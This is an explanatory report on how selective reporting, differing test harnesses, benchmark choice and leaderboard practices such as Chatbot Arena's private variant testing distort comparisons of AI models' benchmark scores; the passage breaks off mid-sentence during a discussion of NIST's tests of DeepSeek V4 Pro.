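# Selectivity and confounding in comparisons of AI models from public benchmarks

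## What does a comparison of two models' scores claim?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare models. Each question or task is called an item. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 items, all multiple-choice questions in biology, physics or chemistry with four possible answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items, the model writes code to solve a realistic problem from a software project, and a suite of tests checks the code. A higher score does not always mean a better model, even when both scores are correct, although most readers would conclude that a model scoring 72 on a benchmark is better than one scoring 65.

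Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace AI benchmarking to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which in the late 1980s needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA settled on concrete problems, public data for building models, and a final test on data that the builders had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka include ranking as part of the method, since they count four components in such a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that lists the models by score.

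During a test, software called a harness (some sources say scaffold) gives the model its prompts, tools and limits. Harnesses differ even for a simple multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results, looked at four public implementations and found four different question templates. The default temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the answers, was 0 in one implementation, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other. Such differences usually matter little for current models on simple multiple-choice tests, but they matter much more when the harness also controls which tools a model may use. In this report, "testing conditions" means everything about a run other than the model and the test items: the harness, the settings, the budget, the provider whose servers run the model, and the scoring rule.

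### Who publishes comparisons, and who relies on them

Most public comparisons come from developers, in the table of scores that accompanies a new model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements for 112 of these releases highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues argue that company blogs and press releases have replaced peer-reviewed papers in defining the state of the art. They also think developers probably ran more benchmarks than they highlighted. That is plausible, but their data cover only the announcements and cannot show what developers left out.

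Researchers rely on release tables too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose which benchmarks to audit from the tables in five recent release reports. It kept every benchmark cited in at least two of them, on the assumption that claims of capability rest on the tests that several developers chose independently.

Independent evaluators also publish comparisons. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with consistent and documented settings, and takes other results from official leaderboards or primary sources. It says it has less insight into how the outside results were produced. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathers scores for more than 22,000 models on more than 2,000 benchmarks in one public repository. For each score, it records whether the model's developer or an outside party ran the test, because incentives and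 trustworthiness can differ between the two.

Governments also compare models, both as evaluators and as customers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in July 2026. Developers submit models, NIST tests them on data that it keeps out of training, and each developer learns how its model compares with others on the same metrics. The General Services Administration, which runs a platform where US agencies try out AI models, agreed in March 2026 to work with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the centre will help it choose and interpret benchmarks before agencies deploy models.

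Scores are also used to assess how dangerous models are, so a mistaken comparison can affect more than a developer's reputation. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions built with the same NIST centre, along with results for about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that a Scale executive called the benchmark another tool for the government "to assess AI risk".

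### Three claims behind one gap

A reader may draw three claims from the scores of 72 and 65, each stronger than the one before. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call these claims descriptive, inferential and evaluative. Their subject is safety testing, where they treat scores as estimates in the same way.

The descriptive claim is that model A scored higher than model B, 72 to 65, on these items in these runs. Nobody can dispute this unless a score was copied incorrectly. But it is of little help to anyone who wants to use either model for something other than this test.

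The inferential claim is that A would do better than B on tasks of this kind generally. Now the score stands in for something nobody has observed, which statisticians call the estimand: the quantity that a score is meant to estimate. Write s = 1 for an item that the model gets right and s = 0 for one that it gets wrong. The score is the average of s over the n items of the benchmark. The estimand is the expected value of s over all the items that could have been in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together license the step from the average to the expected value:

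- The items are independent of the model, so that nobody trained it on them.
- The items are independent random draws from one population.
- There are enough of them for the average to lie close to the expected value.

Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, but they widen the error margins. The condition that questions are drawn at random looks the most doubtful for public benchmarks. Experts curated the questions in DualChem, for instance, rather than drawing them at random from all the questions a chemist might ask.

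NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the benchmark could have contained other questions. NIST's statisticians applied this distinction to 22 language models and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Scores may therefore be good evidence that A beats B on GPQA Diamond without being good evidence that A beats B on hard science questions in general.

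Most readers are looking for the evaluative claim that A is the better or safer model. To show what this claim adds, Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The higher survival rate describes what happened in the trial, and a large enough trial can support the inference that the rate would also be higher among patients in general. Whether the new treatment is superior also depends on side effects, and perhaps on cost and who can get it, so adding more patients to the trial cannot settle that question.

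They add a variant in which the researchers compare survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. Even if both figures were exact, the comparison would be worthless because the estimands do not match. A medical journal would reject such a paper, but they argue that such mismatches are common in AI testing.

DualChem shows that readers can draw opposite conclusions about a model from the same score. FedScoop reports that the best models answered about 67% of its questions correctly, and that models mostly answered even when they had recognised that a question had possible harmful uses. A higher score is a reason for a chemistry student to pick the model, but an official who worries about chemical weapons may see it as a reason for concern. The score alone cannot show which model is better, because that depends on what the reader wants the model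 for.

### Selection and confounding

Selection and confounding are different problems that can each spoil a comparison, but people tend to confuse them. Selection determines which scores readers see, while confounding means that something other than the model differs between those scores.

Selective reporting can distort a comparison even when every published number is correct. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares Indian models with the leading American ones. The Indian models had their strongest results on two older benchmarks, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and MATH-500, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had reported no score on either. The paper attributes many such gaps to deliberate choices, since several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU and the test no longer separates them. It acknowledges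 that a developer may also leave a benchmark out because of cost or market position. It is also possible that nobody ran the test. Because a missing score could have any of these explanations, it would be a mistake to read it as a low score or to assume that it is harmless.

A comparison can be confounded even when developers publish every score. If two developers do so but one gave its model three times as many attempts at each item, the scores are still not comparable. Differences between harnesses, the software used to run benchmarks, cause the same problem and are harder to notice. Evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU for LLaMA 65B, a gap that Batzner and colleagues attribute to different harnesses. A reader who compared the higher figure with another model's score from the stricter harness would have credited LLaMA with nearly 15 points that came from the harness.

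Researchers can reduce selection by choosing the tests and models in advance and publishing all the results. To address confounding, they have to rerun the models under matching conditions, or at least find out how much the mismatch affects the scores.

Selectivity can also cause confounding. If a developer tries its model in five harnesses and prints only the best result, the table compares a tuned run of one model with an untuned run of another. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers who work with their own model every day will know which prompts suit it and have much less feel for a rival's. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls for a record of which settings the evaluators tried and which they discarded. Such a record at least lets outsiders see how much tuning went into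 a score.

### Splitting a published lead into its parts

Some arithmetic makes the effect of unequal conditions exact. Let m(A,a) be model A's expected score on a given benchmark under testing conditions a, that is, the average it would reach over many runs. A typical table sets m(A,a) beside m(B,b): one model under its developer's conditions, the other under somebody else's. Subtract and add m(A,b), the score that A would get under B's conditions, and the published lead splits in two:

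m(A,a) − m(B,b) = [m(A,b) − m(B,b)] + [m(A,a) − m(A,b)]

The bracket that contains both models is the model difference, because the conditions in it are the same. The other contains only A, under two sets of conditions, so it is the condition effect.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A scores 72 in its developer's own harness, and model B scores 65 in a common harness that independent evaluators use for every model. The table shows A ahead by 7 points. When A is later run in the common harness, it scores 61. The model difference is therefore 61 − 65 = −4 and the condition effect is 72 − 61 = 11, which add up to the published 7. A is 4 points behind B when both use the common harness, so its entire published lead came from the difference in harnesses.

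The identity always holds, so it does not establish the size of the condition effect. That requires m(A,b), which readers cannot calculate from the scores of 72 and 65. If A had scored 70 in the common harness, the same published lead of 7 would consist of a 5-point difference between the models and a 2-point harness effect. Distinguishing this case from others with the same published scores requires another run.

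One can also split the lead using the score that B would get in A's harness. If that score were 70, A would lead by 2 in its own harness and trail by 4 in the common one, because A's harness would add 11 points to A's score and only 5 to B's. In that case, which model is better on this benchmark would depend on the conditions of the comparison.

The choice of conditions depends on the question. Epoch AI considers a standardised harness usually enough for comparing models, but considers the leading commercial products necessary for finding out what the frontier can do. NAAIMES says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may vary how they obtain them if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what it can do. A company that plans to use A inside its developer's harness is right to care about the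 72. It should compare that figure with B's score in the best harness available for B, which can't be estimated from the 65.

Where the conditions are identical, a equals b and the condition effect is zero. Evaluators can get close to identical conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran six models from two developers with the same budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens (fragments of text that a model produces while it works towards an answer) per call, but set reasoning effort to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. When developers label their settings differently, evaluators have to judge which settings correspond.

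Real tables contain observed scores, and these scatter around m because a benchmark has finitely many items and a model does not answer the same way every time. With e for the chance error in each score, the full account of a published lead is

published lead = model difference + condition effect + (e(A) − e(B))

and comparisons go wrong in four places. The choice of tests matters because every term belongs to one benchmark, and on another A might trail. So does the choice of models, since somebody decided which version of A to enter and which rival to call B. Sampling supplies the chance errors, and unequal conditions supply the condition effect. One confounder escapes this split. If A met the benchmark's items during training, its score will be too high in the common harness as well, so the advantage sits inside the model difference, where running both models under the same conditions cannot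 remove it.

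## How does the choice of tests change which model leads?

Two models of similar strength will usually each win some benchmarks, so the choice of benchmarks can affect which model appears to lead. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021), which gave this problem its name, examined multi-task benchmarks in language processing, computer vision and other fields of machine learning. It found that swapping the tasks could change the ranking of methods considerably. A method may therefore owe part of its reputation to the tasks its field happened to settle on. Developers who announce a new model have more control over the tests, because they choose from a long list of benchmarks and can do so after seeing the scores.

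### How little release tables overlap

Baack and colleagues measured how much developers' choices of benchmarks overlap. They selected 11 developers based on their ranking in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and their inclusion in Stanford's AI Index. For each release in 2025, they recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcement. They counted minor variants of a benchmark as one benchmark and different sizes of a model as one model. Of the 231 benchmarks in the resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025 (problems from an American mathematics competition), appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

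These figures leave out model cards and technical papers, where developers often print longer tables, so the full overlap is probably larger. Even in wider collections, though, the overlap is small. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and only 23.3% of the cells in its table were filled. If those scores were spread at random, two models would share about seven benchmarks (0.233² × 133). Well-known models will share more, because scores cluster on popular benchmarks, but combining such a sparse table into one ranking creates other problems.

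Developers also disagree about what a benchmark tests. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under reasoning. xAI first called it coding and later "cost-efficient intelligence", while Alibaba has listed it under "text", among other headings. A reader comparing models on reasoning may therefore find a coding score under that heading in one table and a science test score in the next.

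AI developers build some benchmarks themselves. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic built and then highlighted when it released Claude Fable 5. An in-house benchmark may be good, but rival developers have little reason to report their scores on it, so there will be few outside scores for comparison.

A results table can omit even standard benchmarks. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3. The selection also differed from the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, which is a reasonable suspicion, but the announcement alone can't confirm it.

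### A clean sweep between equal models

An example shows how much the choice of benchmarks can affect which model appears to lead. Suppose that models A and B are equally good and that both developers run both models on the same 12 benchmarks. The results are independent, there are no ties, and each model has an equal chance of winning each benchmark. A's developer wants to publish a table of five benchmarks in which A wins every row, so A must win at least five of the 12.

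There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. A wins no benchmark in 1 of them, one benchmark in 12, two in 66, three in 220 and four in 495, which makes 794 outcomes with too few wins. The chance of at least five wins is therefore

1 − 794/4,096 ≈ 0.81

So about 81% of the time, A's developer can publish a table of five benchmarks in which A wins every one. If the developer had named the five benchmarks in advance, A would have had a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of winning them all. The same is true for B's developer. In 61% of cases, A wins five, six or seven of the 12 benchmarks, so both developers can publish tables in which their own model wins every benchmark, and every number in both tables is correct. Statistical corrections for multiple tests could allow for this, but only if readers knew that 12 tests had been run.

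Real benchmarks are seldom independent, which leaves a developer less room to pick favourable ones. Suppose that the 12 benchmarks fall into four groups of three, and that the same model always leads on all three benchmarks in a group. A then needs to lead in at least two of the four groups, and the chance of that is 11/16, or about 69%. If the same model always leads on all 12 benchmarks, the chance falls to 50%.

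Correlation between benchmarks also makes a sweep weaker evidence, even when the benchmarks were chosen in advance. If models A and B are equally good and five benchmarks are independent, A wins all five only about 3% of the time, so a sweep is decent evidence that A is better. If the five benchmarks always agree, A wins all five half the time, because the table is counting the same win five times. A reader therefore needs to know how strongly the benchmarks in a table correlate as well as how many there are.

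### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

A developer's choice of benchmark would hardly matter if all benchmarks of "reasoning" or of "bias" ranked models alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models, 43 of them open, on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities and 39 tested aspects of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, ranked the models on each, and compared the rankings in pairs using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

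Eight of the 56 benchmarks were dropped first, leaving 48. Four were dropped because the best models scored barely higher than the median model, and the other four because the ranking seemed to depend on whether a model had followed the required answer format.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but knowledge and reasoning benchmarks often agreed with each other just as well. Only summarisation benchmarks differed from the rest. The labels are therefore not very informative, and a developer who reports a knowledge benchmark instead of a reasoning one will often get much the same ranking. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability, which they did not adjust for, may drive most of these scores. Their open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Over such a range, large models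 tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so the benchmarks might agree less about two close rivals.

By contrast, correlations were often near zero or negative among safety benchmarks labelled refusal (turning down harmful requests), safety detection or bias. Two bias benchmarks can thus rank the same models in unrelated orders, and the choice between them may decide which model looks fairer. A concept like bias may have several aspects that need not occur together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. If bias does have several aspects, a table with one bias score covers only one of them.

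Developers of recent commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right reply is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. A developer whose model reasons well could therefore report a good bias score without having done much to reduce bias.

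The scoring method also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues tested whether pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks agreed more when they shared a label or a scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model. Both increased agreement, but the scoring method had twice the weight of the label in their regression (0.275 against 0.138). Some apparent agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from shared scoring methods, and benchmarks that all use a language model as judge are less independent than their different names suggest.

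One pair of benchmark types, refusal and over-refusal, is meant to rank models differently. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on them. A very cautious model will therefore lead a table that shows only refusal and trail in one that shows only over-refusal.

### Changing the weights or dropping a benchmark

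Many leaderboards average several benchmarks instead of relying on one, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include and how much each counts. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested how much these choices matter on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. The leaderboard covers 4,576 open models, many of them obscure variants, and leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude. It ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks: IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions), BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro.

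The six overlap heavily. The rankings on BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same information twice. To put a number on the overlap, Sha and Zhao split the variation in scores into separate directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computed

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if six directions share it equally. For the leaderboard it was 1.7, so the six scores vary more like two independent scores than six.

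The leader can change with the weights given to the six benchmarks, even though the set is repetitive. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, with every combination equally likely, and recalculated the ranking each time. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH.

The 38% figure includes some odd weightings, since nearly a fifth of such draws give one benchmark more than half the total weight. When Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of trials, which is probably the better guide to how often sensible evaluators would disagree about first place on this leaderboard. Neither figure applies directly to a release table with four or five rivals, because a leaderboard with thousands of models is likely to have many close together near the top.

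They also removed benchmarks altogether. Without MMLU-Pro, which adds least to the other five, the leader dropped to fourth, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. They then tried all 15 ways of keeping four of the six benchmarks and compared each resulting ranking with the full one using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best set of four (IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro) reached 0.943 and the worst 0.764. Ties aside, the best set puts about 3% of all pairs in the opposite order from the full ranking, and the worst about 12%. Two evaluators who each run four of the same six benchmarks may therefore differ a good deal in how well they reproduce the full ranking.

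### Close pairs on a single benchmark

The same problem arises within a single benchmark, because someone chose its items too. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) asked whether small leads would remain with a different choice of items from the same benchmark. They used item-by-item answers from open models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five older benchmarks.

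For each item, they estimated whether some model families did better or worse than their models' general ability would predict. They kept the half of the items on which the families differed least, and weighted these to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. To avoid tuning the selection to the models being compared, they divided the models by owner, used one group to choose the items and scored the other group on them.

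They then looked at pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other. For comparison, they also scored these pairs on 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed on the selected half | Close pairs reversed on a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
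| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the new order were unrelated to the old one, half of the pairs would reverse, and the share on MMLU-Pro is close to that. A shorter test is noisier, and the random halves show how many reversals to expect from that alone. The selected items reversed many more pairs than the random halves did on four benchmarks, but not on WinoGrande, where the result shows only ordinary noise. MMLU-Pro is derived from MMLU, so the results on those two benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

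The overall rankings changed little. Kendall's tau between the full and the selected ranking was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5–4.2% of all cross-family pairs changed order. A benchmark can therefore rank a large set of models reliably but provide little evidence about which of two closely ranked models is better.

Zheng and Yang do not claim that their selected half measures ability better than the full benchmark, and no family gained from it on every benchmark. So it would be wrong to treat the new order of a close pair as a correction of the old one. A lead of less than one point may depend on which of many reasonable items went into the benchmark.

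### Diversity comes at the cost of stability

Using many different benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them, but it can also make the overall ranking less stable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Diversity is the extent to which the tasks rank the models differently. Stability is the extent to which the overall ranking survives changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as stretching the scale of one task's scores or, where the benchmark combines ranks, adding another model. Across 18 benchmark systems, they found that the more diverse ones were also less stable.

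Two benchmarks are enough to see why. Suppose that the scores are as follows:

| | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 68 | 64 |

Suppose model A scores 80 and 50 on two benchmarks and model B scores 60 and 68, so A leads by one point on average. The organisers then double the length of the first benchmark by adding easy items that both models get right. A's score there rises to 90 and B's to 80, which makes the averages 70 for A and 74 for B. B now leads, although neither model has changed and each still wins the same benchmark as before. If A had led on both benchmarks, widening or narrowing the gaps in this way could not have put B ahead.

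A ranking is most likely to be stable when all its benchmarks rank models in the same order, but it then covers very little of what the models can do. Averaging benchmarks that disagree covers more, but which model leads then depends on how the scores are weighted and scaled, and nobody has a decisive reason to prefer one choice over another.

Sha and Zhao calculated how well an average represents two benchmarks that disagree. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, their average has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of them. Any other positive weighting has a lower correlation with at least one of them. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, with ρ = 0.96, the formula gives 0.99, so the average represents both almost perfectly. For MATH and MuSR it gives only 0.42, because their scores had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 well-known models with detailed scores available.

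Among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, however, MATH and MuSR had a positive correlation of about 0.5. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the switch to the different mix of model sizes, since larger models generally do better at both. A published correlation across thousands of models of all sizes may therefore mostly reflect the advantage of large models over small ones. A buyer is usually choosing between a few models of similar size, and among those the benchmarks may agree much less or even be negatively correlated.

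### Good reasons to report different benchmarks

Release tables can differ for good reasons. The developer of a coding model has no reason to report results on medical questions, and a reader who wants a coding model doesn't need them. The omission becomes a problem when the developer uses a lead on coding benchmarks to make a claim about general intelligence.

Dropping a benchmark that no longer separates the leading models, such as MMLU, isn't suspicious either. New benchmarks also need time to spread. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in the 2025 announcements, 28.1% came out that year. Part of the 38.5% that appeared in a single release must be due to timing, and a count made in 2027 might find some of these in everybody's tables.

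A reader comparing several tables could adopt the rule from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* and ignore any benchmark that appears in only one table. This is a sensible first filter, but it also excludes new and specialised benchmarks, some of which may be the most informative for a particular use.

These innocent explanations fit some missing scores better than others. If a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, we would expect most developers to stop reporting it at about the same time. We would expect a specialised model to lack scores mainly outside its speciality. Neither explanation works when a general-purpose model's table omits a benchmark that rivals still report and on which their scores differ widely, so readers can fairly ask for the missing score.

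The other common reply, that large gaps survive a change of tests, is mostly true. In the example with 12 independent benchmarks, if A is clearly better and has a 70% chance of winning each one, B's developer can still find five wins to publish about 28% of the time. If A's chance is 90%, this falls to less than 0.5%. Chan similarly thinks that it is reasonable to believe a large gap, but that differences of less than one point on a benchmark mean little.

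There is no sharp line between the two. When Zheng and Yang widened their comparison to all pairs of models within five points of each other, the selected items on the same four benchmarks still reversed a larger share of pairs than random halves did, by 5 to 19 percentage points.

A model that trails by nearly five points overall can still be the better one for a particular user. Chan recalls that Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. PaLM did better in most categories, but code-davinci-002 was substantially better at coding and mathematics. Chan used code-davinci-002 to help write research code, and it was the better choice for that purpose.

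## How does the choice of versions and rivals change the result?

Even with a fair set of benchmarks, developers choose which version of their model to enter and which rivals to list beside it. They train many versions before releasing one. Most of the evidence about the choice of versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where developers can test several versions privately.

### How Chatbot Arena rates models

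Chatbot Arena, which has since become LMArena and then simply Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some of them face stronger opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method also common in sports and online gaming, which gives each model i a strength β(i) such that

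P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(j) − β(i)))

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points:

Arena Score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

If we ignore ties, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 17 points ahead should win about 52%. Two models can be compared without having met, as long as they have faced common opponents. But the method assumes that the votes behind each rating are an unbiased sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best.

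### Publishing the best of several variants

Suppose a developer enters 10 identical copies of a model under different names. Their scores will differ by chance. If the errors in their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 10 scores will on average be about 1.54σ above the model's true score. The expected excess is 0.56σ with two copies, 1.87σ with 20 and 2.25σ with 50.

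For evenly matched models, σ is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 10 identical copies should therefore score about 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14 points too high.

Real variants also differ in their true scores. Suppose those true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points, and the best of 10 variants should score about 32 points above the average variant. On average, about 29 of those points come from the winner's higher true score and the other 3 from luck.

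More votes would remove the luck but not the 29 points. The dispute over private testing is mainly about whether those points count as a distortion.

### How much private testing happened, and what it was worth

Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify who trained them, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.

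The researchers then simulated the benefit of testing more variants, but the paper reports two different results. In its summary of findings, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, whereas in its main text and appendix, 20 variants raise it by about 50. The first result requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second requires only about 27. The 50-point gain is better supported because the appendix explains how the researchers obtained it.

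They also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that this assumption had nothing to do with the Arena. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise. LMArena saw nothing wrong with the real differences, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

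They were right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. Both scores had margins of roughly 20 points either way, and if these are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Still, that noise was enough to move a model past four others. The margins for the two larger variants barely overlap, so part of their 38-point gap is probably real.

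The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are closer than their exchange suggests. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 18 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gain for this number of variants. The exact expected maximum is 14 points, not far from the operators' figure of 11. A gain of that size can change the order of close rivals, but it won't move a weak model to the top.

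The real gains are harder to judge. In the example above, a developer whose variants average 1200 could release one with a true score of about 1229. That variant should rank above a rival's only entry with a true score of 1220, so the ranking would not mislead a user who wants the model that Arena voters prefer. But the developer chose the variant for its appeal to those voters, so its lead may shrink on other tasks. The ranking would also be poor evidence about which developer trains better models in general, because one had 10 tries and the other had one.

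LMArena also argued that the effect of luck fades once the public version collects fresh votes. This is true, but the fading can be slow if the site keeps the earlier votes in the average. After 3,000 votes in private testing, 2,000 fresh votes would reduce a 10-point gain from luck only to about 6 points.

Singh and colleagues also believe that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. An open policy is fairer than a secret one, but large companies will still have more variants to enter.

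### Llama 4 and the Arena's later rules

A more basic problem arises when the tested version is not the one that people can use. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report. Users were puzzled because Maverick did not seem better to them than some of the models it had beaten. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators explained that Meta had entered an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly available version to the site and promised to change their rules.

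More votes could not have corrected this error. They would have made the experimental version's score more precise, but most readers of the leaderboard wanted to know about the public version.

The rules have since become stricter about matching versions. Under LMArena's September policy (2025), a model that developers tested before release stays marked "preliminary" until it collects enough fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, requires developers who offer a model on the site shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

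Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking the Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many each developer could test at once, perhaps to three. An undated policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. But once testing of a publicly released model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Readers can therefore be more confident than in early 2025 that a listed score belongs to the public model, but they still cannot see how many private variants it outscored.

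### Which rivals are in the pool

On the Arena, a model's rating also depends on which other models remain active. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in contests by spring 2025, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. The old votes still count, but they come from a time when visitors asked different questions. Non-English prompts, for instance, rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

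Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model could affect a ranking, using four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beat D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on the other. Halfway through, the mix shifted towards the second kind. When D stayed in the contest, it could recover against B. When the researchers retired D at the halfway point, B's early wins still counted in its favour, and the final order of all four models changed. The example was invented and the differences between tasks were large, so it shows only that the effect is possible. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and since September 2025 its policy has promised a public list of them.

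In an ordinary release table, a model's own score does not depend on its rivals, but the impression it makes does. In April 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. CAISI (2026) published the results on nine benchmarks next to those of three American models. Counting the wins from its rounded scores gives three different pictures of DeepSeek V4:

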